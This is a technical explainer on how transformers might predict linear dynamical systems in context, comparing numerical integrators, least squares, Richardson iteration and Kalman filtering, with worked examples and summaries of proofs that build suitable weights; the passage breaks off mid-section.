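# Which numerical algorithms transformers use to predict dynamical systems in context

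## Dynamical systems, in-context prediction and the numerical methods in question

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current large language models. It takes a sequence of vectors and, at each position, predicts the next one. Researchers train transformers on trajectories as well as text. A trajectory is a series of measurements of a system over time, such as the position and velocity of a weight on a spring. If the training data cover many different springs, the trained network can predict the motion of a spring that was not in the data from a short stretch of its past, and its predictions usually improve as the stretch gets longer. This improvement is called in-context learning, and it happens without any change to the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

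How accurately a frozen network predicts is a separate question from which procedure it uses. It might estimate the system's law from the part of the sequence it has read and then apply that law, as in regression. It might keep a running estimate of a quantity obscured by noise, as a Kalman filter does. It might step a differential equation forward in time, as a numerical integrator does, or use a cruder method, such as finding the earlier moment most like the present one and copying what followed. Which of these procedures transformers use was still an open question in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025), whose theorems concern how accurately a suitable transformer can predict noisy linear systems.

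### Trajectories and observations

A dynamical system has a system state, meaning the numbers that fix it at one moment, and a rule for how those numbers change. The standard example is the harmonic oscillator, a weight on a spring, whose position x obeys

ẍ + 2γẋ + ω²x = 0.

The dots stand for rates of change, ω sets how fast the weight swings, and γ sets how quickly friction damps the swing. The system state is the pair s = (x, v) of position and velocity, which together determine all later motion. The equation then becomes ds/dt = As, where A is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−ω², −2γ). Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained small transformers on trajectories of this system.

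A recording samples the system state at intervals of Δt. As Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, set the problem up, any model that predicts one step ahead has to approximate the map that carries each sampled state to the next. For a linear dynamical system that map is a matrix F, the one-step map:

sₜ₊₁ = F sₜ + wₜ.

The term wₜ is process noise, meaning random disturbances to the system itself, which is zero for an idealised spring. Some experiments draw F at random instead of deriving it from a differential equation.

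The model may not see the system state directly. It sees observations yₜ = H sₜ + rₜ, where the matrix H picks out or mixes parts of the state and rₜ is measurement noise. Under full observation the model gets the whole state at each step. Under partial observation it gets less, and a single reading may no longer settle what comes next: a weight passing through the centre of its swing could be moving left or right. For an undamped spring two positions are enough, because

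xₜ₊₁ = 2cos(ωΔt) xₜ − xₜ₋₁.

With ω = 1 and Δt = 0.5, positions of 1 and then 0.8776 give 1.755 × 0.8776 − 1 = 0.540, which is the exact next position. An autoregressive model predicts the next observation as a weighted sum of earlier ones, and its order (two in this case) is the number of earlier observations in the sum. A delay embedding is a stack of successive observations that stands in for an unseen system state. Takens' theorem extends this idea to nonlinear systems by showing that, under suitable conditions, delayed measurements are enough to reconstruct the set of states on which the system settles.

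*On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on 50-step trajectories from 10,000 randomly drawn systems, then tested it on 10,000 unseen systems, comparing it with a Kalman filter. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) trained a small transformer on only one system and had it forecast a different one without retraining.

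*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) defines in-context learning in a way that is not specific to neural networks. Ordinary least squares regression counts as an in-context learner under this definition because it takes in examples and returns a prediction. A transformer differs in that it learns its algorithm by training on a distribution of problems.

### Tokens, attention and activations

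Each vector that enters a transformer is called a token. For a trajectory, a token usually holds one observation, which a learned matrix maps to a longer vector eₜ. Some models also include a code for the observation's position in the sequence.

Attention then mixes information across positions. Three more learned matrices turn each eₜ into a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value uₜ. Position t compares its query with the keys at its own and all earlier positions, and the comparisons determine a weighted sum of the values:

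zₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ uᵢ, with aₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ/√d),

where d is the length of the keys. The exponentiate-and-divide operation is the softmax. It makes the weights aₜᵢ non-negative and forces them to sum to one, so the output is an average of the values. Theorists often study linear attention, which drops the softmax and uses qₜ·kᵢ itself as the weight. Linear attention weights can be negative.

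The transformer adds zₜ to the vector already at position t and passes the sum through a small feed-forward network, which acts on each position separately. Attention and the feed-forward network make up one layer. A layer can run several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and a deep transformer stacks many layers. A final learned matrix turns the last layer's vector into the prediction. Training lowers the squared error of the predictions at every position, and the weights stay fixed afterward.

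The vectors that the network computes at each layer and position are its activations. Some papers call them hidden states, which can be confused with the state of the physical system. The networks in this literature are much smaller than language models. Kantamneni and colleagues used one to five layers with activations of two to 32 numbers. The main model in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) solved regression problems and had 16 layers with activations of 512 numbers. Neither architecture has a component designed to store a system state or invert a matrix, so a model that does either must have learned to do so in training.

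### Stepping a linear differential equation

For a system that obeys ds/dt = As, the exact state one step later is exp(AΔt) s, where the matrix exponential is the infinite series

exp(AΔt) = I + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2! + (AΔt)³/3! + …

*The matrix exponential*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa, differentiates this series term by term and gets A times the same series. So for a linear differential equation, the one-step map F equals exp(AΔt).

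Numerical integrators approximate this. Euler's method keeps only the first two terms, sₙ₊₁ = sₙ + AΔt sₙ. It takes the present rate of change and holds it constant for the whole step, which costs an error proportional to Δt² each time. Linear multistep methods draw on several earlier states and their rates of change:

sₙ₊₁ = Σⱼ αⱼ sₙ₋ⱼ + Σⱼ βⱼ AΔt sₙ₋ⱼ,

with fixed coefficients αⱼ and βⱼ. (The second sum may also include the rate of change at the next state, in which case each step means solving an equation.) A common example is the two-step Adams–Bashforth rule, sₙ₊₁ = sₙ + AΔt(1.5 sₙ − 0.5 sₙ₋₁). A truncated Taylor expansion of order k goes back to the present state alone and keeps the terms of the series up to (AΔt)ᵏ/k!, so that Euler's method is the case k = 1.

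For the undamped oscillator with ω = 1, A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the series sums to the matrix with rows (cos Δt, sin Δt) and (−sin Δt, cos Δt). If the oscillator starts at position 1 with velocity 0, the exact next state is (cos Δt, −sin Δt), and the third-order Taylor expansion gives (1 − Δt²/2, −Δt + Δt³/6). The table has the numbers for a short and a long time step. Its Adams–Bashforth row assumes that the method is also given the exact state one step before the start.

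| Method | Next state, Δt = 0.5 | Next state, Δt = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | (1, −0.5) | (1, −2) |
| Two-step Adams–Bashforth | (0.880, −0.531) | (0.091, −3.416) |
| Third-order Taylor | (0.875, −0.479) | (−1, −0.667) |
| Matrix exponential (exact) | (0.878, −0.479) | (−0.416, −0.909) |

At the short step, about 8% of the oscillator's period, every method is at least roughly right and the Taylor expansion is nearly exact. At the long step, about a third of a period, the approximations fail. Euler's method leaves the weight where it began but moving at twice the greatest speed it can reach. The Adams–Bashforth rule is even less accurate. The Taylor expansion puts the weight at the far end of its swing with a speed of 0.667, though it should be at rest there.

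Euler's method also becomes inaccurate over a long run, even with small steps. Each step multiplies the oscillator's energy by 1 + ω²Δt², a factor of 1.25 at the short step above. In an example from astrobytes-edu's *The Failure of Naive Integration*, a page of course notes, the step is only 0.02, but the energy still grows about 3.5-fold over ten periods. Over a fixed interval, Euler's method does converge to the exact solution as the number of steps n grows, since (I + AΔt/n)ⁿ approaches exp(AΔt). A hundred Euler steps of 0.02 take the oscillator from (1, 0) to (−0.424, −0.928), close to the exact state at time 2.

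These differences can help an experimenter tell the methods apart. Kantamneni and colleagues drew their time steps from the range between zero and one period, so a network that relied on a single Euler or low-order Taylor step would make large errors on much of their data.

Kantamneni and colleagues use "matrix exponential method" to mean that the network multiplies the present state by the matrix exp(AΔt), however it obtained that matrix. This is weaker than computing exp(AΔt) from a given A, which is a problem in its own right in numerical analysis. Moler and Van Loan (2003) reviewed many ways to do it in *Nineteen Dubious Ways to Compute the Exponential of a Matrix* and judged none completely satisfactory. The transformers receive neither A nor Δt, only a list of positions and velocities, so whichever integrator they imitate, they must first work out the quantities it uses from that list.

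### Least squares on past transitions

One way to get the one-step map from the list bypasses A altogether. Each pair of neighbouring states in the context is an example of the map at work, so a regression can find the matrix that best predicts each state from the one before it. At time t it minimises

L(F) = ½ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − F sᵢ‖²,

summing over the transitions so far, and the minimum has a closed form:

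F̂ = (Σᵢ sᵢ₊₁sᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

The prediction is then F̂sₜ. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) hypothesised that a trained transformer optimises this objective as it processes its context. For a fully observed linear system with Gaussian process noise, the minimiser is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of the one-step map. A common variant, ridge regression, adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to the second sum before inverting it. This keeps the estimate stable when the context is short and corresponds to a Gaussian prior on F.

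For the oscillator with Δt = 2, the first three states are (1, 0), (−0.416, −0.909) and (−0.654, 0.757). The two transitions between them determine a two-by-two matrix with rows (−0.416, 0.909) and (−0.909, −0.416), which is exactly exp(AΔt). The regression used neither ω nor Δt, and the long time step caused no error. On clean, fully observed linear data, least squares and the matrix exponential therefore make the same predictions once the context contains enough independent transitions. They are hardly competing methods, because the matrix exponential is the matrix that multiplies the state and least squares is a way to estimate it from the context.

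Gradient descent reaches the same answer more slowly. It starts from some guess F and repeatedly moves against the slope of L:

F ← F + η Σᵢ (sᵢ₊₁ − F sᵢ)sᵢᵀ,

where η is the step size. Suppose a one-number system shrinks by a factor of 0.9 each step, and the context holds the states 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The closed form gives 1.629/1.81 = 0.9 at once. Gradient descent from zero with η = 0.3 gives 0.489 after one step, 0.712 after two and 0.814 after three. With larger states the method is slow along any direction in which the system has hardly moved, because the matrix Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ is small there. Still, it suits a transformer in one respect. Each step is a sum over past positions, as attention is, and a stack of layers could carry out one step per layer.

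There is also a recursive route, which keeps the inverse matrix R from the closed form and corrects it as each state s arrives:

R ← R − (R s sᵀ R)/(1 + sᵀ R s).

This replaces a matrix inversion with multiplications and one division by a number. All these versions compute characteristic quantities, called intermediates, on the way to the answer, such as the sum Σᵢ sᵢ₊₁sᵢᵀ, the inverse R or the estimate F̂. Much of the evidence about trained transformers comes from attempts to find these intermediates.

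Under partial observation, the same regression uses the last k readings, stacked together, in place of the system state. The cruder alternative, which estimates no matrix, scores each past state by its similarity to the present one, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses them to average the states that followed. Two attention layers can do this easily, which makes it a serious candidate. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that its error generally grows much faster than that of least squares as the dimension of the data rises.

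### The Kalman filter

When observations are noisy, the last one is a poor guide to the system state by itself. The Kalman filter combines it with everything that came before. It carries an estimate ŝ of the system state and a covariance P, which measures how uncertain the estimate is, and it alternates two stages. The prediction stage moves both forward through the system's own dynamics:

ŝₜ⁻ = F ŝₜ₋₁ and Pₜ⁻ = F Pₜ₋₁ Fᵀ + Q.

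The update stage corrects them with the new observation:

Kₜ = Pₜ⁻Hᵀ(H Pₜ⁻Hᵀ + R)⁻¹,

ŝₜ = ŝₜ⁻ + Kₜ(yₜ − H ŝₜ⁻) and Pₜ = (I − KₜH)Pₜ⁻.

Q and R are the covariances of the process and measurement noise (this R is not the inverse matrix of the previous section), and the superscript minus marks a quantity before the correction. The gain K determines how far the new observation moves the estimate. The filter minimizes mean squared error among all estimators if the noise is Gaussian, and among linear estimators otherwise.

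As a scalar example of one step, let F = 0.9, Q = 0.1, H = 1 and R = 0.5, and let the previous estimate be 0 with variance 1. The prediction stage leaves the estimate at 0 and gives a variance of 0.81 + 0.1 = 0.91. The gain is 0.91/(0.91 + 0.5) = 0.645. If the observation is 1, the estimate moves to 0.645, its variance falls to 0.323, and the next predicted output is 0.9 × 0.645 = 0.581.

The gain falls from 0.645 to 0.420 at the next step and settles at 0.311. From then on, the filter follows a fixed rule in which the next prediction is 0.620 times the last prediction plus 0.280 times the new observation. Substituting the rule into itself repeatedly turns it into a weighted sum of observations, with weights of 0.280, 0.174, 0.108 and so on, starting from the most recent. After ten terms, the remainder is 0.008 times the prediction from ten steps ago.

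An autoregressive model of modest order can therefore approximate the filter almost perfectly. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2026) prove the general version for any stable steady-state filter in *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*. They add that the two compute differently, since the filter stores one small estimate, while the autoregressive model stores a long window of observations and needs many more parameters.

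The filter needs F, H, Q and R before it can start. A transformer reading an unfamiliar trajectory usually has none of them, so, as von Oswald and colleagues note, its task is harder than classical Kalman filtering. Experiments differ in whether they supply these parameters. In *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, Akram and Vikalo (2024) put them at the start of the sequence, before the observations, in their basic design, but withheld some of them in other runs. Agreement with a Kalman filter therefore means something different when the transformer has to infer the system itself.

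### Representing, matching and computing

Least squares, the matrix exponential and the Kalman filter each fit some trained transformer in some setting, but "fit" covers claims of very different strength. Akyürek and colleagues' work on regression, which predates most of the work on dynamical systems, is a useful model because it distinguishes between these claims.

The weakest claim is that a transformer can represent an algorithm, meaning that some setting of the weights makes the network carry it out. Akyürek and colleagues proved this for one step of gradient descent and for one update of ridge regression by writing down the weights. They noted that such constructions show how many layers and how large an activation are enough to implement an algorithm, but that training may not find the implementation. A proof of this kind therefore keeps an algorithm among the candidates without identifying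 which one a given network runs.

A stronger claim is that a trained network's outputs match an algorithm's. The usual measure is the squared prediction difference, the average squared gap between the two sets of predictions over many contexts and test points. Akyürek and colleagues noted that it measures agreement "regardless of the algorithm used to compute this output", and Kantamneni and colleagues give an example in which two methods produce the same output. Suppose y = wx for an unknown w, and the context shows that y = 6 when x = 2. To predict y at x = 5, the network could get 15 either by computing w = 6/2 = 3 and multiplying by 5, or by multiplying the known y by 5/2 without computing w.

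Comparing a transformer's outputs with those of candidate algorithms is informative only to the extent that the candidates' predictions differ on the test data. Euler's method and the matrix exponential are easy to tell apart at a time step of 2. Once the context is long enough, the matrix exponential and least squares make the same predictions on noise-free oscillator data, so no amount of it can distinguish them. Telling a Kalman filter from a ten-term autoregressive model by their predictions would require a very precise comparison.

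The strongest claim is that the network computes the algorithm's intermediate quantities and uses them in its prediction. Researchers typically test whether it computes them with a probe, a simple regression that estimates an intermediate quantity from the network's activations. Even if the probe succeeds, the quantity may be a by-product that plays no part in the prediction. It may also belong to a rival method, since at small time steps exp(AΔt) is almost the same matrix as I + AΔt, so activations that encode one will tend to encode the other.

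Kantamneni and colleagues tried to address the first worry with four criteria. First, the intermediate should be readable from the activations, and second, models that encode it better should predict better. Both criteria are correlational. Third, the intermediate should account for most of the variation in some set of activations. They test this with a reverse probe, a regression from the intermediate to the activations, and count it as weak causal evidence. Fourth, replacing the activations with those for a different value of the intermediate should change the prediction in the way the method implies. Only the fourth criterion directly tests whether the model uses the intermediate.

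Even then, it matters which quantity is tested. In a partially observed system the coordinates of the state are arbitrary: replacing s with Ss, for any invertible matrix S, leaves the observations unchanged if F and H are adjusted to match. A search for a Kalman filter's estimate ŝ in the activations can therefore expect to find it only up to such a change of coordinates. Sattar and colleagues show that a network can hold this estimate without running the filter. They train a two-layer linear network that reads a fixed window of past inputs and outputs. With enough data from one system, its middle layer closely approximates the Kalman estimate, up to the choice of coordinates, even though the network has no recursion, no covariance and no separately computed gain.

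## Proofs that a transformer can run a Kalman filter or least squares

All the proofs for linear dynamical systems construct suitable weights, and they differ mainly in how the network obtains the system's dynamics. Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, build the dynamics into the weights, so their network can filter only that system. Akram and Vikalo supply the system's matrices in the prompt. In the main construction of *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, the network receives only past states and must estimate the dynamics from them.

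### A filter for one system

Goel and Bartlett begin with given matrices F and H. They assume that the system is observable, which means that enough successive noise-free readings would determine its state. They use the Kalman filter in its settled form, in which the gain no longer changes:

ŝ*ₜ = (F − LH) ŝ*ₜ₋₁ + L yₜ₋₁.

The constant gain L equals FK in the previous section's notation. In that section's one-number example, F − LH was 0.620 and L was 0.280. This recursion is linear, but softmax attention is not, and Goel and Bartlett point out that the softmax could in principle make the two sets of estimates diverge for any choice of weights. Their proof that some choice of weights prevents this has two parts.

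The first part concerns the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of stored values. The weight on a stored point zᵢ depends on its distance from a query point z, and for single numbers it is proportional to exp(−β(z − zᵢ)²), a Gaussian bell curve. Softmax attention exponentiates the product of a query and a key, which is not a squared distance. But the squared distance expands to z² − 2zzᵢ + zᵢ², and if each token contains (1, z, z²), a fixed matrix can assemble exactly these terms:

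The expression −β(z − zᵢ)² equals φ(z)ᵀ A φ(zᵢ), where φ(z) = (1, z, z²) and A is β times the matrix with rows (0, 0, −1), (0, 2, 0) and (−1, 0, 0).

A softmax block can therefore compute the kernel average exactly, as long as a nonlinear embedding computes the squares beforehand. For vectors, the embedding must include the products of all pairs of entries. It has ten entries for a two-dimensional state and a one-dimensional observation, and its size grows with the square of their combined dimension.

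In the second part, Goel and Bartlett choose the kernel so that the average approximates the filter. Each token embeds a pair, the network's own previous estimate ŝᵢ₋₁ and the observation yᵢ₋₁. The attention block applies one Kalman step to each pair,

s̃ᵢ = (F − LH) ŝᵢ₋₁ + L yᵢ₋₁,

and averages the results over the last m time steps:

ŝₜ = Σᵢ aᵢ s̃ᵢ, with aᵢ proportional to exp(−β‖s̃ᵢ − s̃ₜ‖²).

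The output ŝₜ then goes into the next token. The most recent candidate, s̃ₜ, is exactly the Kalman step from the network's last estimate. It gets the largest weight because its distance from itself is zero, but the other candidates shift the average away from it. A larger β reduces this shift. Suppose the window holds two candidates, 0.40 from the previous step and 0.58 from the current one. The output is 0.491 with β = 1, 0.573 with β = 100, and almost exactly 0.580 with β = 1,000.

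The error bound follows from this. A candidate at distance γ from s̃ₜ can shift the average by at most γ exp(−βγ²), which is small for near candidates because they are near and for far ones because their weight is tiny. The worst case is 1/√(2eβ), so one pass through the network differs from one Kalman step by at most m/√(2eβ). These errors do not pile up over time, since each step multiplies the old error by F − LH, whose powers shrink to zero. Goel and Bartlett's theorem is that for every ε > 0 some β keeps ŝₜ within ε of the Kalman estimate at all times. It suffices that

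β ≥ m²κ² / (2e(1 − ‖θ‖)²ε²),

where F − LH = MθM⁻¹ with ‖θ‖ < 1, and κ = ‖M‖‖M⁻¹‖.

In the one-number example, θ is 0.62 and κ is 1. For a window of ten steps and an error of at most 0.01, the formula requires a β of about 1.3 million. The kernel's width, the distance at which the weight falls to 1/e, is then about 0.0009, while the state typically varies by about 0.7. An attention block this sharp puts almost all its weight on the latest token.

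A longer window thus makes filtering harder in this construction, because the β that the bound requires grows with m². With m = 1, the average has a single term and the network is exactly the Kalman filter. The order of the earlier tokens makes no difference, so the network needs no positional encoding. The theorem shows that the softmax does not prevent filtering, but it does not explain why a network would gain from attending to a long history. Goel and Bartlett note that the proof uses only the stability of F − LH, so it also holds for the H∞ filter, which uses a different gain.

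This network differs from networks trained on trajectories in two ways. It receives its own past estimates as input, so the recursion runs through the token sequence and one layer is enough. Its weights also contain F, H and L, so it does no in-context learning, and filtering another system requires building another network.

### A filter that reads the system from the prompt

When each training sequence comes from a newly drawn system, the weights cannot store F. In Akram and Vikalo's construction, the prompt gives F, Q, H and R before the observations, and fixed weights run the Kalman recursion on whatever matrices are given. The construction uses operations that Akyürek and colleagues devised for regression.

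Akyürek and colleagues treat each activation vector as scratch memory divided into blocks, where a block can store a number, a vector or a flattened matrix. They prove that one transformer layer can perform any one of four operations on these blocks. Mov copies a block from one position to a later one, mul multiplies two blocks as matrices, aff adds linear transformations of two blocks and a constant, and div divides a block by the absolute value of a single entry. These operations are based on their Read-Arithmetic-Write operator. Each position uses attention to read a block averaged over a chosen set of positions, uses the feed-forward network to combine it with one of its own blocks by addition or entry-by-entry multiplication, and writes the result to a third block without changing the rest of its memory.

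A feed-forward network can approximately multiply two of its inputs, even though it only applies a fixed curve to weighted sums. The curve in these networks is the GeLU, σ(x) = (x/2)(1 + erf(x/√2)), where erf is the error function from statistics. For small x, σ(x) + σ(−x) is nearly √(2/π) x², so two units can approximate a square. Squares give products, because xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²]. After rescaling, the sum gives 0.00998 for the square of 0.1 but 0.856 for the square of 1, so the weights have to shrink the numbers before squaring them and enlarge the answer afterwards. Division can come from layer normalisation, a standard component that divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries. If one entry c and its negative are much larger than everything else in the vector, the standard deviation is nearly proportional to |c|, so normalising in effect divides the other entries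 by |c|.

With these operations, a Kalman step for a scalar observation y = hᵀs + noise takes about fifteen lines. One possible order is below. The right-hand column continues the one-number example from the previous section (F = 0.9, Q = 0.1, h = 1, R = 0.5), starting from an estimate of 0.645 with variance 0.323 and a new observation of 0.5.

| Operation | What it computes | Example |
|---|---|---|
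| mov | ŝ and P from the previous position; F, Q, h, R from the prompt | 0.645 and 0.323 |
| mul | ŝ⁻ = Fŝ | 0.581 |
| mul | FP | 0.290 |
| mul | (FP)Fᵀ | 0.261 |
| aff | P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q | 0.361 |
| mul | g = P⁻h | 0.361 |
| mul | hᵀg | 0.361 |
| aff | v = hᵀg + R | 0.861 |
| div | K = g/v | 0.420 |
| mul | hᵀŝ⁻ | 0.581 |
| aff | e = y − hᵀŝ⁻ | −0.081 |
| mul | Ke | −0.034 |
| aff | ŝ = ŝ⁻ + Ke | 0.547 |
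| mul | Kgᵀ | 0.152 |
| aff | P = P⁻ − Kgᵀ | 0.210 |

The first five lines carry out the filter's prediction stage, the next four compute the gain, and the last six correct the estimate and its covariance.

Only the division requires the observation to be scalar. The gain contains the inverse of HP⁻Hᵀ + R, which is a matrix when there are several readings per step, and none of the four operations can invert it. With one reading, H is a single row hᵀ and the matrix reduces to the number v. Since v is the variance of the predicted observation, it is always positive, so dividing by its absolute value is the same as dividing by v.

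Akyürek and colleagues use the same device for regression. Recursive least squares is the special case of the Kalman filter in which the state never changes (F is the identity and Q is zero), R is 1, and h is the input x of a regression example. The filter's estimate is then the vector of regression coefficients, and the lines for g, v, K and P combine into the recursive update from the previous section, with P as the inverse matrix. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer can perform one such update, starting from the ridge regression prior, in a fixed number of layers and with activations whose length grows as the square of the input dimension d. Kalman filtering adds the prediction stage and needs a similar amount of memory, because P, F and Q are all square matrices.

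The procedure takes about fifteen operations per observation. Some of them do not depend on each other and can share a layer, which reduces a step to about ten layers. The steps must run in sequence, because each one starts from the ŝ and P that the previous step produced, so fifty observations would take about 500 layers. The deepest networks that Akyürek and colleagues tried had 16. A network could start from a rough guess a few steps back, since the starting point affects the filter's estimate less with each step, and it would then need the same depth for any context length. Even so, ten steps would take about a hundred layers. A small trained transformer whose predictions agree with the Kalman filter over a long context is therefore very unlikely to be carrying out this list of operations.

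### Least squares from the states alone

A network that is given no matrices can estimate F from the transitions it has seen. A theorem in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* gives a number of layers that is enough to do this almost as well as least squares does. It assumes that

- the network sees the full system state, which starts at zero and follows sₜ₊₁ = F sₜ + wₜ;
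- the noise wₜ is independent from step to step and Gaussian, with the same variance σ² in every direction;
- the eigenvalues of F lie between two constants f_min and f_max, which are themselves strictly between 0 and 1.

The last condition means that, apart from the noise, every system decays towards zero without oscillating. This excludes the undamped oscillator, whose one-step map has complex eigenvalues of size 1. The error is the expected squared distance between the prediction at the last step T and the noise-free value F s_T, for the F in the class that is worst for the network. For large enough T, there is a linear-attention transformer with a number of layers proportional to log T whose error is at most a constant times (log T)/T. The constant depends on σ, f_max and the dimension d, and grows at most polynomially with d.

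The construction starts from the closed-form least-squares prediction of the previous section, written with averages as B C⁻¹ s_T, where

B = (1/T) Σ sᵢ₊₁sᵢᵀ and C = (1/T) Σ sᵢsᵢᵀ.

The awkward part is the inverse. Instead of computing C⁻¹, the network looks for the vector z that solves Cz = s_T, by a classical method called Richardson iteration. It starts from z = 0 and repeats

z ← z + α(s_T − Cz),

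with a fixed step size α. At the solution the bracket is zero and z stops changing.

Each repetition takes one layer. The product Cz equals (1/T) Σ sᵢ(sᵢᵀz), which is linear attention with z as the query and the past states as both keys and values. The layer's feed-forward part, a single matrix here, then adds αs_T. After the iteration, one more layer computes Bz = (1/T) Σ sᵢ₊₁(sᵢᵀz), using each past state as a key and its successor as the value. Each token therefore stores two consecutive states. It also has two blocks that start at zero, and the network builds up a copy of z in each. The last layer needs both copies because its attention adds Bz to the z already in one block. The feed-forward matrix then subtracts the other copy, leaving only the prediction.

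In the one-number example with states 1, 0.9 and 0.81, C is 1.81 and B is 1.629, using sums in place of averages. Three steps of the iteration with α = 0.3 give z = 0.243, 0.354 and 0.405. The predictions Bz are then 0.396, 0.577 and 0.659, approaching the exact value of 0.729. Multiplying the three gradient descent estimates of F from the previous section by the present state, 0.81, gives the same predictions. The two procedures agree exactly in any dimension as long as gradient descent starts from F = 0 and uses the same step size, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

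Gradient descent on F updates a d × d matrix, while the Richardson network stores only the vector z and never forms an estimate of F. Each of its tokens has 4d entries, which is fewer than the matrix has when d is greater than four. A probe for the one-step map at a single position could therefore fail on a network whose predictions almost exactly match those of least squares.

The number of layers needed grows only with log T because the iteration's error only has to fall below the error of exact least squares. Noise makes exact least squares miss the true F by a squared error of roughly (log T)/T, and each layer multiplies the iteration's own error by a constant factor below one. That factor can still be close to one. The proof bounds the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of C by 16d/(1 − f_max²), which is about 84 for d = 1 and f_max = 0.9. At that ratio, even with the best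 step size, a layer cuts the error by little more than 2%, so reducing the squared error a thousandfold takes about 145 layers. The bound is loose, though. In one dimension C settles near σ²/(1 − f²), which varies only about fivefold over these systems, so about nine layers would be enough for the same reduction.

### What one linear layer cannot do

*In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* also proves a negative result for systems with one number as their state, sₜ₊₁ = f sₜ + wₜ, where f lies between f_min and f_max. The network is a single linear attention layer whose feed-forward matrix is fixed to the identity. The proof also sets some attention weights to zero so that the prediction is a multiple of the present state alone. This leaves four trainable numbers, which must stay below a fixed bound that can be arbitrarily large. As the context length T grows without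 limit, the worst-case error of the best such layer stays above a positive constant that depends only on σ, f_min and f_max.

The reason is visible in the quantities the layer can use. It has access to the average of sᵢ², which converges to σ²/(1 − f²), and to the average of sᵢsᵢ₋₁, which converges to f times that. Its prediction is a fixed combination of the two multiplied by the present state, so in the limit it multiplies the present state by

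(σ²/(1 − f²)) (α₂ + α₁f),

where the weights determine α₁ and α₂. The correct multiplier is f. For the two to agree, α₂ + α₁f has to equal f(1 − f²)/σ², and a straight line can meet that curve at no more than two values of f between 0 and 1.

With σ = 1, the weights α₁ = −0.51 and α₂ = 0.63 make the layer multiply the present state by f, as it should, when f = 0.5 or f = 0.9. With the same weights, it multiplies the state by 0.535 when f = 0.7 and by 0.55 when f = 0.2. Least squares would get f in every case by dividing the average of sᵢsᵢ₋₁ by the average of sᵢ², but the layer cannot divide.

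The missing division matters less in ordinary regression. When the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, their covariance is the same for every task, so training can store its inverse in the weights. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* showed that a single linear layer then reaches zero error in the limit of long contexts. In a dynamical system the states come from the dynamics, so their covariance changes with F, and the network has to compute the inverse anew for each sequence, which it does in the Richardson layers.

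The lower bound is proved only for a restricted layer and one-dimensional systems. The paper gives reasons to expect the same for a general linear layer and for higher dimensions, but no proof. The bound does not apply to softmax attention, which contains a division. There is also a wide gap between one layer and a number of layers proportional to log T, and the paper leaves open whether some fixed depth could bring the error to zero as the context grows.

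A single layer is at a greater disadvantage when the observations are noisy. Vlǎdǎrean, Zhang and Sra (2026), in *On learning linear dynamical systems in context with attention layers*, construct the optimal weights for one linear attention layer in that setting and show that the layer performs one step of gradient descent on an autoregressive model of order one. Such a model uses only the last observation, whereas the Kalman filter in the one-number example puts well over half of its total weight on earlier ones.

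### From possible weights to trained ones

A construction shows how much depth and memory are enough for each candidate algorithm, but not which algorithm a trained network uses. For least squares on past transitions, the recursive algorithm needs activations of size d² and, if it runs one update after another, a number of layers proportional to the context length. Richardson iteration needs far fewer layers, and its activations have size 4d. A network with few layers and short activations is therefore unlikely to use the recursive algorithm, but it could still be using one that no one has written down.

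None of the positive results involves training. Goel and Bartlett leave it to future work, and *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* lists as open whether a transformer trained on linear dynamical systems would achieve the worst-case accuracy that the construction guarantees. Its theorem also allows the network's depth to grow with the context length, whereas a trained network's depth is fixed. If a trained network ran a fixed number of Richardson steps with one step size, its error would fall at first as the context grew and then level off at the error left by the unfinished iteration, while the error of exact least squares would keep falling. Experimenters can look for that plateau in a trained network.

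## The weights of one-layer models: one gradient step, and what softmax rules out

A single layer of linear attention is small enough to understand from its weights, which affect its output only through two matrix products. One determines how strongly each position attends to every other, and the other determines what the layer adds to a token as a result. If both products match those of a known algorithm, the layer runs that algorithm on every input. Such a match is therefore stronger evidence than matching predictions, which may agree only on the test data.

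### One layer as one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues give each token three parts, (F₀sₜ, sₜ, sₜ₋₁). F₀ is an initial guess at the one-step map, so the first part is a first prediction of the next state. Their Proposition 1 states weights with which one linear attention layer turns this prediction into the one that a step of gradient descent on past transitions would give. The layer uses

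- the present state sₜ as the query;
- the earlier state sᵢ₋₁ of each stored transition as the key;
- η(sᵢ − F₀sᵢ₋₁) as the value, which is the step size η times the error that the guess makes on that transition.

The layer therefore adds

η Σᵢ (sᵢ − F₀sᵢ₋₁)(sᵢ₋₁ᵀsₜ) = η [Σᵢ (sᵢ − F₀sᵢ₋₁)sᵢ₋₁ᵀ] sₜ

to the first part of the token. The two sides are equal because sᵢ₋₁ᵀsₜ is just a number. The square bracket on the right is minus the gradient of the squared error L at F₀. The first part of the token therefore becomes (F₀ − η∇L(F₀))sₜ, which is the prediction of the one-step map after one gradient step.

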